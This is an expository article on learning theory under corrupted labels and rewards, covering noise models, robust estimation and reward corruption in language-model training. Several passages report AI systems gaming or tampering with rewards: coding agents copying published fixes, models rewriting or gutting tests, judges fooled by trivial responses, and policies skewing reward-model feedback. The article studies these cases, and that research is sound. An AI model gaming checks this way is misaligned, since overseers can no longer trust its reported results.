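# Learning from partly tampered rewards: what the theory of corrupted labels guarantees and where it stops

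## Corrupted labels and corrupted rewards: the basic setting

Machine-learning systems learn from labels attached to examples or scores given to actions, which people, sensors or other programs supply. Some of these labels and scores are false. A tired annotator may mark a spam message as genuine, an attacker may plant forged records, or a test suite may pass a broken program. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) traces the mathematical study of the problem to work by the statisticians John Tukey in 1960 and Peter Huber in 1964. The theory that grew from it consists of guarantees, which limit how much accuracy a method loses when at most a given share of the data is false, and impossibility results, which show that no method can do better once the false share exceeds a given level.

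Developers now train language models largely on rewards, and a learner's own behaviour can make its reward false, a possibility that the classical theory of labels leaves out. Corruption here means any difference between the given label and the correct one, or between the reward a learner receives and the one its designers intended. The corruption rate is the share of examples or responses with such a difference.

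### Learning from labelled examples

The usual mathematical model of learning from labels is the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. There is an unknown rule f, such as one that sorts messages into spam and genuine mail, and an unknown distribution D over inputs. The learner receives n pairs (x, f(x)), where each x is drawn independently from D, and outputs a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a fresh draw from D. An algorithm learns a class of rules if, for every rule in the class and every distribution, it outputs a hypothesis with error below a chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The original model assumes that every label is correct. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, call this assumption arguably unrealistic. In the noise models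 they compare, part of the sample can be corrupted before the learner sees it.

In this model, D does not depend on h, so a learner about to produce a bad spam filter receives the same messages as one about to produce a good one. The final test compares h with the correct rule f, so it is clean even if the sample contained false labels.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the learner follows a policy, written π, which is its rule for choosing an action or response in each situation. It then receives a numerical reward instead of the correct answer, and adjusts the policy to make high-reward actions more likely. It sees rewards only for the actions it takes, so the policy determines which data it collects. For example, a language model that writes one program for a task receives a score only for that program, not for the others it could have written.

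In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguish the true reward, which the designers intend, from the observed reward, which the learner receives. In one of their examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and collected many points but lost every race. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy, so the circling boat does badly despite its points.

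Ordinary reinforcement learning tolerates noisy rewards because repetition averages out random errors, such as a sensor reading sometimes a little high and sometimes a little low. But in the lagoon, the agent receives the same false points on every lap, so more laps only reinforce the wrong estimate.

Researchers can't observe the true reward during training, so they can compare it with the training reward only when they have a more accurate signal to stand in for it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made this comparison on medical and scientific questions. A single judge model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training reward, and a panel of reference models served as a better, though still imperfect, approximation of the true reward. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time. The reward from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply in both fields, while the panel's reward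 improved much less and then levelled off.

### Reward models, verifiers and the group comparison

A language model's observed reward usually comes from one of two sources. One is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human or AI judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy writes several responses to a prompt x and an annotator picks the better of two. As Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, set out, the reward model r usually learns from these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ as

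σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The data include which response was chosen but not the reason.

Training then maximises the policy's expected reward minus a penalty, β·KL(π ‖ π₀). The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting policy π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

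The other source is a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects a response. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on a verifier's output. RLVR keeps the objective just described but replaces the reward model with a function that returns a fixed reward (10 in that work) if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. For school mathematics problems, the function extracts the final number from the response and compares it with an answer key. The formula assumes that the check accepts a response exactly when the answer is correct, so the reward is corrupted whenever the check accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one.

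The reward a verifier gives fairly often fails to match whether the response is correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors and sort verifiers by what they do with a response. Answer checkers compare it with a reference answer, execution-based checkers run it (a program against unit tests, a proof in a proof assistant), and model-based verifiers have a language model judge it. A string-matching checker may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", which withholds a reward that the policy has earned. Verifiers can also accept wrong responses and so reward mistakes.

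RLVR also needs a method for turning verdicts into changes to the policy. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, 64 in that work, and each response i receives an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where rᵢ is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a response's advantage is entirely a matter of its value relative to its peers from the same prompt. If the verifier gives the whole group the same verdict, no response stands out and the group teaches nothing.

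As a running example, suppose a coding model trains against a test suite. The suite rejects 60% of the model's responses and accepts the other 40%, made up of 38% that are correct and 2% that are wrong. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average observed reward is 0.40. Of the accepted responses, 5% (2 in 40) are wrong. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, call this share, averaged over prompts, the hack fraction.

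A group of 50 responses in these proportions has 30 rejected, 19 correct and accepted, and 1 wrong and accepted. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each rejected response gets an advantage of about −0.82 and each accepted one about +1.22. The wrong response that was accepted gets the same advantage as the 19 correct ones because the advantage depends only on the rewards, which are the same for all 20.

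Error rates with different denominators are easy to confuse. Wrong accepted programs make up 2% of all responses and 5% of accepted responses. If every rejected program is wrong, then wrong accepted programs also make up 2 in 62, or about 3.2%, of wrong responses, which is the verifier's false-positive rate. Under the same assumption, the average true reward is 0.38 and the corruption rate is 2%.

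Measured error rates for verifiers can be much higher. One study collected by Gupta and Joshi found that the original tests for MBPP, a set of programming problems, accept 15.3% of the programs that a longer test suite rejects, although on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. A language model judging answers to mathematics problems had a false-positive rate of 33.6%. On the same problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones.

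### Three questions about any corruption, and a fourth

The harm from corruption depends on which labels are false as well as on the corruption rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labelled messages have false labels. If the false labels happen to be spread evenly, most labels for each kind of message are still correct, and a learner can follow the majority. If an adversary puts all 50 on the 60 invoices in the sample, the learner will get invoices wrong, and the other 940 messages cannot correct the error. An adversary who reads the sample first can target the invoices this way, but one who must commit to a plan beforehand cannot know how many invoices the sample will contain.

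A model of corruption must therefore specify how much of the data may be false, who chooses the false part, and what the chooser knows. Blanc and Valiant's framework covers all three. It assigns a cost to changing a data point x into y and requires the average cost over the sample to be at most 1. If every change costs 1/η, the adversary can alter at most a fraction η of the points. An infinite cost forbids a change, so giving every change to an input infinite cost describes an adversary who can falsify only labels. The framework separately specifies whether the adversary sees the sample before choosing its changes. The best-known models, which differ on these three points, are random label flips, Huber contamination, malicious noise, nasty noise and corruption budgets.

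Theorems about labelled data take the answers in the data as given and treat the corruption rate η as a constant, fixed before learning begins. Reward learning also raises the question of whether the learner's behaviour can change the answers, and the rest of the subject depends on this question.

The spam filter's learning algorithm cannot affect the corruption. It receives the n examples it requests, and learning poorly does not raise η. Training the coding model can change how much corruption there is, which cases are corrupted, and what information guides their selection. The 2% rate of wrong programs that pass the tests depends on both the test suite and the policy. If an update makes those programs twice as likely, the rate becomes 4% even though the tests haven't changed. Training also partly determines which cases are corrupted, since it favours whatever scores well, and the rewards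 provide information about what the suite lets through without access to the suite's code.

The policy still differs from the adversary in the theorems, which chooses the most damaging corruption available. Training only pushes the policy towards higher observed reward, which often also means higher true reward. The policy may never come across an error that an adversary would have used at once. Corruption is learner-caused when its amount or location depends on the learner's actions. Whether a guarantee holds under this kind of corruption has to be worked out case by case.

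### Three routes from behaviour to false reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three ways a learner can corrupt its own reward. The learner can game the reward function without changing it, tamper with the process that produces the reward, or, as a specific form of tampering, influence the feedback that trains the reward function.

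The simplest way is to exploit an error that already exists. Gupta and Joshi report that some judge models can be led to approve a response that consists only of a colon. A policy that learns to answer with a colon collects the full reward without any change to the judge. This works only for errors with a pattern, because a policy cannot learn to trigger errors that a verifier makes at random, independently of what the response contains. An error is exploitable if the verifier wrongly accepts responses with a trigger that the policy can learn to produce.

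Developers encounter this route in practice. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes coding agents that were supposed to repair bugs in software repositories but instead found the published fix, in leftover files or over the network, and built their patch from it. The tests passed. The patch may even have been correct, so whether the reward is false depends on what the designers wanted to score. The reward could be true if they wanted only working code, but they wanted a repair worked out from the bug report and the code at hand, and by that standard it is false.

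A learner with enough access can also alter the check. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment for observing this. The model must combine a list of numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file that holds the problem and the file that holds the test. It can therefore solve the problem honestly by filling in the expression, or cheat by rewriting the test to always return True or changing the target to one that is easy to reach. Because the task is arithmetic, the experimenters can compute the true reward exactly from the original problem, and they keep it out of training.

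Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents at the time were mostly unable to tamper seriously. In the Countdown work, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it could not find a solution, while producing example solutions for other models to learn from. Tampering also requires access, and how often agents have it is a separate question. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models write access to their own evaluator, and both learned to replace its assertions with print statements. Wu and Tang present the set-up as a stress test that imitates a permissions mistake, and note that restricting access to the tests is generally the simpler remedy.

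The slowest route to a corrupted reward is through the data used to train the next reward model. Hahm and colleagues describe a policy that writes good responses that keep mentioning "AI" and poor ones that do not. Annotators prefer the good ones, but the comparisons record only which response won, so a reward model trained on them learns to reward the word "AI" as well as quality. Training on that reward then makes the policy use the word more. Every label can be an honest and accurate judgement of quality, and the reward will still be wrong, because the policy's habits determined which comparisons the annotators saw.

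A policy can influence its own later rewards even in ordinary training. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* builds new training sets for the reward model from the current policy's samples, mixes in 10% historical data, and continues training the policy on the updated reward model. Updating the reward model makes sense because an old one may no longer score a changed policy's outputs accurately, but it also lets the policy's outputs affect the scores it receives in the next round.

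## Random label flips and Huber contamination

The simplest model of false labels is random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced in 1988. Each label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below one half, so neither an adversary nor the learner influences which labels are false. These errors average out, and a short calculation shows how much extra data the learner needs.

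Suppose a candidate rule h gives the wrong answer on a share e of inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label if h is wrong and the label did not flip, which has probability e(1 − η), or if h is right and the label flipped, which has probability (1 − e)η. The two add up to

η + (1 − 2η)e.

The correct rule has e = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the labels. Every other rule disagrees with more of them, so a learner can find the correct rule by choosing the one with the fewest disagreements, without knowing which labels were flipped.

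Flipping labels at random with probability η shrinks the difference in measured error rate between the correct rule and a rule with error e, from e to (1 − 2η)e. The random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. The data needed therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with a flip rate of 10%, a rate of 40% takes 16 times as much data and a rate of 49% takes 1,600 times as much, while at 50% the labels contain no information.

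For a list of N candidate rules, Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a number. The inequality limits the probability that an average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes misses its expected value by more than t to at most 2e^(−2nt²). If every rule's measured disagreement is within (1 − 2η)ε/2 of its expected value, the rule with the fewest disagreements has error at most ε. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ once

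n ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

With 1,000 candidate rules and ε and δ both at 5%, that is about 13,200 examples at a flip rate of 10% and 212,000 at 40%.

Counting disagreements for every rule takes too long when there are very many rules. Theorists usually study this difficulty on halfspaces, which are rules that add up weighted features of the input and answer yes if the total passes a threshold. A spam filter that gives points for suspicious words is an example. When labels are flipped at random, an algorithm from 1996 can still learn halfspaces to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, as Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) recount in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*.

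### Unequal error rates

A verifier usually makes its two kinds of error at different rates. Let p be the true pass rate, the share of responses that are correct. If the verifier accepts correct responses with probability TPR (its true-positive rate) and wrong ones with probability FPR (its false-positive rate), the expected observed reward is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Rearranged, this is

expected observed reward = FPR + J × p, with J = TPR − FPR.

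J, the Youden index, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are independent of correctness. If J is negative, the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong response than a correct one, and training on its verdicts favours wrong responses. When both error rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η, the same factor as in the calculation for labels.

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, then J = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A policy with a true pass rate of 60% has a measured pass rate of 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 52%, and a better policy with a true rate of 65% has a measured rate of 55.5%. The policies are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, so measuring it equally reliably takes about twice as much data (1/0.7² ≈ 2). A designer who knows both error rates can recover the true pass rate, as (0.52 − 0.10)/0.7 = 0.60.

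The same factor appears in GRPO, which scores each response against the others in its group. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant FPR. In a large group with a true pass rate of 60%, the average advantage of correct responses is 2.04 higher than that of wrong ones with a perfect verifier, and 1.40 higher with this verifier. The update is still in the right direction on average, but about two thirds as strong.

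All this requires the two error rates to be the same for every policy and every response. Suppose a second policy is correct only 55% of the time, but the verifier accepts 25% of its mistakes. Its measured accuracy is then 0.25 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 55.25%, higher than the better policy's 52%, and more data will only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

### Massart noise

Human annotators misjudge borderline messages more often than obvious ones. Massart noise allows for this by giving each input x its own flip probability η(x), which the learner does not know. The model requires only that η(x) ≤ η < 1/2, so on every input the label is more likely to be right than wrong.

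Capping the flip rate η(x) at η is enough to preserve the data requirement. Each input on which a rule h is wrong adds 1 − 2η(x) to h's expected disagreement with the labels, which is at least 1 − 2η. The correct rule therefore still has the lowest expected disagreement, by at least as wide a margin as under uniform flips at rate η.

Learning becomes computationally hard when the flip rates vary in an unknown way. With uniform flips, an algorithm can correct the averages it measures because the noise shrinks them all by the same factor, but no single correction works when the rates vary. Robert Sloan asked in 1988 whether an efficient algorithm exists even for a simple kind of halfspace. For three decades, according to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020), nobody knew an efficient method that reached even 49% error when each label's chance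 of being flipped was capped at 1%.

*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gives an algorithm that works for any distribution of inputs, runs in time polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε, and reaches error η + ε. This error counts disagreements with the noisy labels, so even the correct rule has an error, called OPT, equal to the average of η(x). η can be much larger than OPT. If annotators flip 30% of the labels on 1% of messages and make no mistakes elsewhere, OPT is 0.3%, but the algorithm is only guaranteed to reach an error just above 30%.

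Two kinds of evidence suggest that efficient algorithms cannot do much better. One concerns statistical query algorithms, which use data only through estimated averages and include many, but not all, learning algorithms. Theorists have proved without further assumptions that no efficient algorithm of this type beats a constant multiple of η, and later work sharpened the limit to η itself.

The other kind of evidence covers every polynomial-time algorithm but rests on the cryptographic assumption that the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard. In LWE, an algorithm receives many pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector of n integers modulo q. Either every y is the inner product of its x with the same hidden vector, plus a small random error, or every y is random, and the algorithm must determine which. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues convert such pairs into labelled examples. If there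 is a hidden vector, the labels follow a halfspace with Massart noise, and if there is none, they are nearly independent of the inputs. A learner that could get its error well below η in the first case would therefore solve LWE, because it could not get its error that low in the second.

The theorem assumes that no algorithm solves learning with errors (LWE) in time 2^O(n^β) for any β below 1, when the modulus q is at most polynomial in n and the errors have size about √n. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time learner achieves error below a constant multiple of η, even when OPT is almost as small as one over a polynomial in the dimension.

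AI systems and cryptographers tested related assumptions hard in 2026, but the theorem's assumption, plain LWE, still stands. The attack that Anthropic published in November is a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, whose vectors have extra algebraic relations that plain LWE lacks. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream systems using either kind of lattice. Daniel Simon's August claim of a polynomial-time quantum algorithm did apply to plain LWE, but within days three researchers proved that the algorithm cannot work. Their result still stood in October, after Simon had revised his paper, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

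Algorithms for plain LWE have improved, but not enough to matter here. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, gives one that takes time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n). That is slower than 2^O(n^β) for every β below 1, and the algorithm applies to other combinations of modulus and error size. October also brought a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, but the Massart theorem does not assume that hypothesis. The algorithm behind the refutation is also slow. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that its exponent is of order n log log n/√(log n), which grows faster than n^β for every β below 1.

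Learners can avoid the hardness result by making assumptions about the inputs. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) explains that efficient algorithms reach OPT + ε at any cap below one half if the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as the Gaussian, and the halfspace's boundary passes through the origin. A user still has to know that the inputs are Gaussian. A testable learner checks this on the data and gives its guarantee only if the check succeeds. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) provides the first testable learner for all halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, and leaves other distributions open.

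The requirement that every flip probability stay below one half is a more serious problem for verifiers. A fixed test suite usually returns the same verdict every time it runs on the same program. If it accepts a wrong program, the flip probability for that program is 1, however rare such programs are.

### Huber contamination

Peter Huber's model of 1964 drops the cap on individual examples and limits only the total share of false data. The learner receives draws from the mixture

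(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the true distribution and Q is any distribution at all. Here ε is the contaminated share, no longer the target error. Since Q need not resemble noise, contamination can create a bias that remains however much data the learner collects.

The size of this bias follows from asking when two different truths, P₁ and P₂, can produce the same data. The total variation distance d between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. For pass-or-fail rewards, it is simply the difference between the two pass rates. The observed distributions coincide if

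(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂, or ε(Q₁ − Q₂) = (1 − ε)(P₂ − P₁).

Let Q₁ consist of the outcomes that are likelier under P₂, in proportion to the excess, and let Q₂ consist of those that are likelier under P₁. The excess has total weight d on each side, so scaling each side up to a full distribution gives Q₁ − Q₂ = (P₂ − P₁)/d. The two sides are then equal exactly when

d = ε/(1 − ε).

If P₁ and P₂ are closer than this limit, the adversary can fill the rest of its share with the same data in both cases. No method can then tell P₁ from P₂, because the observed data have the same distribution under both. At ε = 5%, the limit is 5.26 percentage points.

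Contamination of 5% can reverse the ranking of two actions with true pass rates of 60% and 65%. Suppose the contaminated rewards are always passes for the first action and always failures for the second. The first action's observed pass rate is then 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 = 62%, and the second's is 0.95 × 0.65 = 61.75%. A learner that picks the action with the higher average will choose the worse one, and more trials will only increase its statistical confidence in that choice. An observed rate of 62% shows only that the true rate lies between 60% and 65.26%.

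In the running example, the test suite wrongly accepts 2% of the coding model's programs, so the corresponding limit is 2.04 points. Corruption cannot reverse the ranking of two versions of the model that differ by more than this, provided neither has a corruption rate above 2%.

### The median, filtering and lists of answers

For rewards or measurements on a continuous scale, the plain average can do much worse than this limit. If 1% of the values are contaminated and equal 10,000, the average moves by about 100, and larger values move it further. The median resists this because it depends on how many false values lie above or below it, not on their size.

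Suppose the true data are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the adversary places its 5% of the data far to the right. The observed median is the point with 0.50/0.95, or 52.6%, of the true data below it, which is 0.066σ above the true median. No estimator can have a smaller worst-case bias. Two such Gaussians with means 0.132σ apart are at total variation distance 5.26%, which is close enough for 5% contamination to make their observed distributions identical. Any estimate is then off by at least 0.066σ for one of them.

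Data with rare extreme values are harder to protect from contamination. In a distribution with standard deviation σ, a fraction ε of the genuine values can lie as far as about σ/√ε from the mean, and they contribute about σ√ε to the mean. A learner that cannot tell these values from planted ones cannot avoid an error of about that size, which is roughly 0.22σ at ε = 5%.

The median also becomes less accurate as the number of measurements per example grows. Taking the median of each of d measurements separately can leave an error of 0.066σ in each, for a total Euclidean error of 0.066σ√d. With 10,000 measurements, that is 6.6σ. Statisticians had long known of estimators whose error does not grow this way, but they generally had no efficient way to compute them. Efficient algorithms appeared in 2016.

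Their main idea, filtering, relies on the fact that false data cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance. If a fraction ε of the data is false and moves the mean by Δ, the false points must lie on average Δ/ε from the true mean in the direction of the shift. They add about ε(Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε to the variance along that direction. At ε = 5%, moving the mean by σ raises the variance from σ² to about 20σ². A filter finds the direction in which the data vary most and compares that variance with the level expected from clean data. If the variance is too high, the filter removes or down-weights the most extreme points along that direction and repeats the test. Otherwise, it returns the mean.

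The remaining error depends on what the designer knows about the clean data. If the designer knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is of order σ√ε. If the clean data are Gaussian with known variances and correlations, a finer test reduces the error to order εσ√(log(1/ε)). Neither rate grows with the number of coordinates.

None of this helps with pass-or-fail rewards, because a false pass looks exactly like a true one. The median shows only whether most of the rewards are passes, and the uncertainty of ε/(1 − ε) remains.

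Once half the data are false, an adversary can fabricate a second data set that looks as plausible as the true one, and no method can give a single reliable answer. List-decodable learning returns several candidates and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. If only 20% of the data are true, the adversary can arrange the rest into four shifted copies of the true data, so the list needs five candidates to cover five equally plausible clusters. In general, if a share α is true, the list needs about 1/α candidates. Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant showed in 2017 how to compute such a list efficiently when estimating a mean, with an error of order σ/√α up to logarithmic factors. One can then use a little trusted data to choose from the list.

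A list of candidate answers can't always be computed efficiently. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of data that come half from one linear relation and half from another. Finding both relations is computationally hard in general, even without any other noise.

### Rewards under random contamination

Filtering relies on the clean data being well spread out, but in reinforcement learning they may not be, because a learner's choices affect which situations it meets next. Chen and colleagues avoid this assumption in their study of the contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a situation in each round, picks one of K actions and observes the loss (a negative reward) for that action alone. The expected loss is a linear function of known features. After the learner chooses, the round is corrupted with a fixed probability ε, independently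 of other rounds. If it is corrupted, an adversary who knows the situation, the action and the whole history can report any loss.

For any ε below one half, their algorithm keeps the regret after T rounds, measured in true losses, to the order of

σε√(K log(1/ε)) × T

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. Here σ measures the ordinary noise in the losses. The average regret per round does not vanish, but it does not depend on the range R of possible losses either. This matters where losses are usually predictable but sometimes enormous, as when a robot arm can apply far more torque than a task needs.

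The standard robust methods do not achieve this. Chen and colleagues prove that fitting a line by minimising any convex loss, including the Huber loss, can leave an error that grows with R. Their method alternates between fitting by ordinary least squares and reweighting the data points, with a constraint on how the reweighted inputs spread across directions.

The guarantee depends on the corrupted rounds being chosen at random. In a variant of the regression problem behind the algorithm, the adversary may choose which rounds to corrupt, up to the same share ε. Suppose the reward is w × x, where w is either R or −R, and x is 0 in 95% of rounds and 1 in the rest. Only the rounds with x = 1 carry information about w. Random corruption at a 5% rate leaves most of those rewards true. An adversary that chooses its 5% can falsify them all, much as one could target the invoices in the spam sample,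 and the learner then cannot determine the sign of w. A policy that has found an exploitable error creates a similar concentration of corruption without any adversary, since its corrupted rewards all fall on the responses that use the trigger.

In longer tasks, where an action also affects later situations, the errors from false rewards can spread further. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state as the immediate reward plus γ times the value of what follows. The blog post *Why Vanilla Q-Learning Breaks Under Corrupted Rewards* constructs a five-state task in which Q-learning fails. Suppose that in one state the left action truly earns 1 and the right action −1, but on 5% of visits an attacker reports −39 for left and +39 for right. The average observed reward is then 0.95 − 1.95 = −1 for left and +1 for right. Q-learning settles on these averages and prefers the wrong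 action. In general, a bias in individual rewards can become up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large in the estimated values, or 100 times as large for γ = 0.99.

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, replace each incoming reward with a robust estimate. Their algorithm stores all rewards observed for a state and action and splits them into two halves. It uses one half to find cut-off points for extreme values, then averages the values in the other half that fall between them. If the estimate is implausibly large, which can happen while data are scarce, the algorithm sets it to zero. The algorithm needs an upper limit on ε as an input.

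After T steps, the error in the values is at most of order 1/√T, the usual rate without corruption up to logarithmic factors, plus a term of order

σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ)),

where λ is the frequency of the rarest combination of state and action. The size of the false rewards does not appear, so reporting 39 million instead of 39 gains the attacker nothing. Maity and Mitra also prove that an error of order σ√ε/(1 − γ) is unavoidable, by constructing two tasks with different values whose observed rewards have the same distribution.

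An agent can also learn a defence. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained a transformer to choose actions from a record of past rewards while a population of attackers learned to falsify that record. Each step is corrupted with probability ε, and the attacker sees the state, the action and the true reward. The trained model beat standard and robust bandit algorithms against a learned attacker, and the defence also worked against attackers that adapt to the agent's past behaviour. Unlike the Q-learning result, this defence has no proved limit on the damage.

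Maity and Mitra point out that contamination does no lasting harm when an action's true reward is always the same number and ε is below one half. Most observations of the reward will eventually equal that number, so their median recovers it exactly. The argument assumes that each observation is corrupted independently. Many verifiers seem to have a fixed true reward, since a program is either correct or not, but a test suite that wrongly accepts a program will normally accept it again, so the median of a hundred runs is the same false pass.

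## Malicious noise, nasty noise and what the adversary can see

In Huber's model, the false examples are picked at random, and the adversary controls only what they contain. Learning theory also studies stronger adversaries, who may choose which examples to falsify or read the data before choosing. How much damage they can do depends on whether they can remove correct examples and whether the learner has to give one fixed answer for each input.

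### What each adversary picks and sees

Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, a year after the PAC model. Examples arrive one at a time. With probability 1 − η the learner receives a correct pair (x, f(x)), with x drawn from D, and with probability η the adversary supplies any input with any label. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li give this adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the correct rule, the distribution, the learner's internal state and the examples sent so far, but not of future examples. They chose a worst-case model because errors such as hardware faults may be rare but still corrupt the data unpredictably.

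*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) introduced nasty noise, in which the adversary sees all n clean examples before choosing which ones to remove and what to put in their place. The only restriction is that the number it replaces must follow the binomial distribution with parameters n and η, so it is usually close to ηn. Statisticians call almost the same model strong contamination.

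In agnostic noise, the adversary can change only labels and must choose its changes before seeing the sample. It picks a labelling g, which may be partly random, that differs from f with probability at most η on an input drawn from D. The learner then receives pairs (x, g(x)). A variant called nasty classification noise lets the adversary change about ηn of the labels after seeing the sample.

The earlier example of 1,000 messages with 60 invoices shows why it matters whether the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt. At η = 5%, a nasty adversary can relabel 50 of the 60 invoices, so a learner that follows the majority gets invoices wrong. A malicious adversary also controls about 50 examples, but these replace randomly selected messages, only about 3 of which are invoices. Even if the adversary makes all 50 falsely labelled invoices, about 57 correctly labelled ones remain, so the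 majority label is still correct.

### Two rules that produce the same data

The malicious adversary fails here only because invoices are slightly too common. Suppose they make up a share t of all messages, and treat them as a single input that appears many times. Correctly labelled invoices then make up a share (1 − η)t of the data, and the adversary can add falsely labelled ones up to a share η. The two are equal when

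t = η/(1 − η).

Now take two rules, f₀ and f₁, that disagree about invoices and agree about everything else. Whichever is correct, the learner sees as many invoices labelled spam as labelled genuine, and the data on other messages are the same. Because the data have the same distribution in both cases, collecting more does not help. A deterministic rule, which always gives the same answer for the same input, must label invoices either spam or genuine. If that label is wrong, the rule's error is t, which is 5.3% at η = 5%.

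This proof simplifies Kearns and Li's, which handles positive and negative examples separately. They state the result as a limit on the noise rate. A learner can guarantee error below ε only if the noise rate is below ε/(1 + ε), so a target error of 10% requires a noise rate below 9.1%. The limit η/(1 − η) also applies to Huber contamination, because in both models the adversary can only add false data to a random selection of true data.

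A nasty adversary can hide the answer for a larger group, because each flip removes a correct label and adds a false one. Suppose invoices make up a share 2η of messages. The adversary tosses a fair coin for each invoice in the sample and flips the label if the coin lands heads. Each example then changes with probability 2η × ½ = η, so the number of changes has exactly the binomial distribution that the model allows. The labels on invoices are now coin tosses whether f₀ or f₁ is correct, and a deterministic rule that picks the wrong one has error 2η. If η = 5%, that error is 10%, and in a sample of 1,000 the adversary flips the labels on about 50 of roughly 100 invoices.

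The coin-tossing attack changes only labels and does not depend on the sample, so the limit of 2η also applies to agnostic noise. Random flips at the same overall rate of 5% do no lasting harm, because they leave 95% of the labels correct on every kind of message. The adversary instead concentrates its flips on a tenth of the messages, where the flip rate reaches one half, just beyond what the Massart model permits.

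These errors count disagreements with the correct rule f, whereas much of the literature on agnostic noise counts disagreements with the noisy labelling g. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, points out that a deterministic rule can reach error of about η by the second measure. In reward learning, agreement with g corresponds to observed reward and agreement with f to true reward. A spam filter may match 95% of the noisy labels and still misclassify 10% of messages.

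The provable limit on malicious noise is lower when the learner sees only one kind of example. Kearns and Li consider rules that label an example positive only if several conditions on its n yes-or-no features all hold. If the learner receives only positive examples, no method guarantees error below ε once the malicious noise rate reaches ε/(n − 1). With 20 features and a target error of 10%, that limit is about 0.5%, compared with 9.1% in the general bound.

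### Matching the limits by search

As with random flips, a learner with unlimited computing time can reach both limits by empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. Under malicious noise, the correct rule disagrees only with the false examples, and there are about ηn of those. The chosen rule h has no more disagreements than that. Even if all of them fall on the (1 − η)n clean examples, h is wrong on at most a share η/(1 − η) of the clean examples.

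Under nasty noise, h again disagrees with at most about ηn examples in the corrupted sample. That sample differs from the clean one in about ηn examples, so h is wrong on at most about 2ηn of the clean examples.

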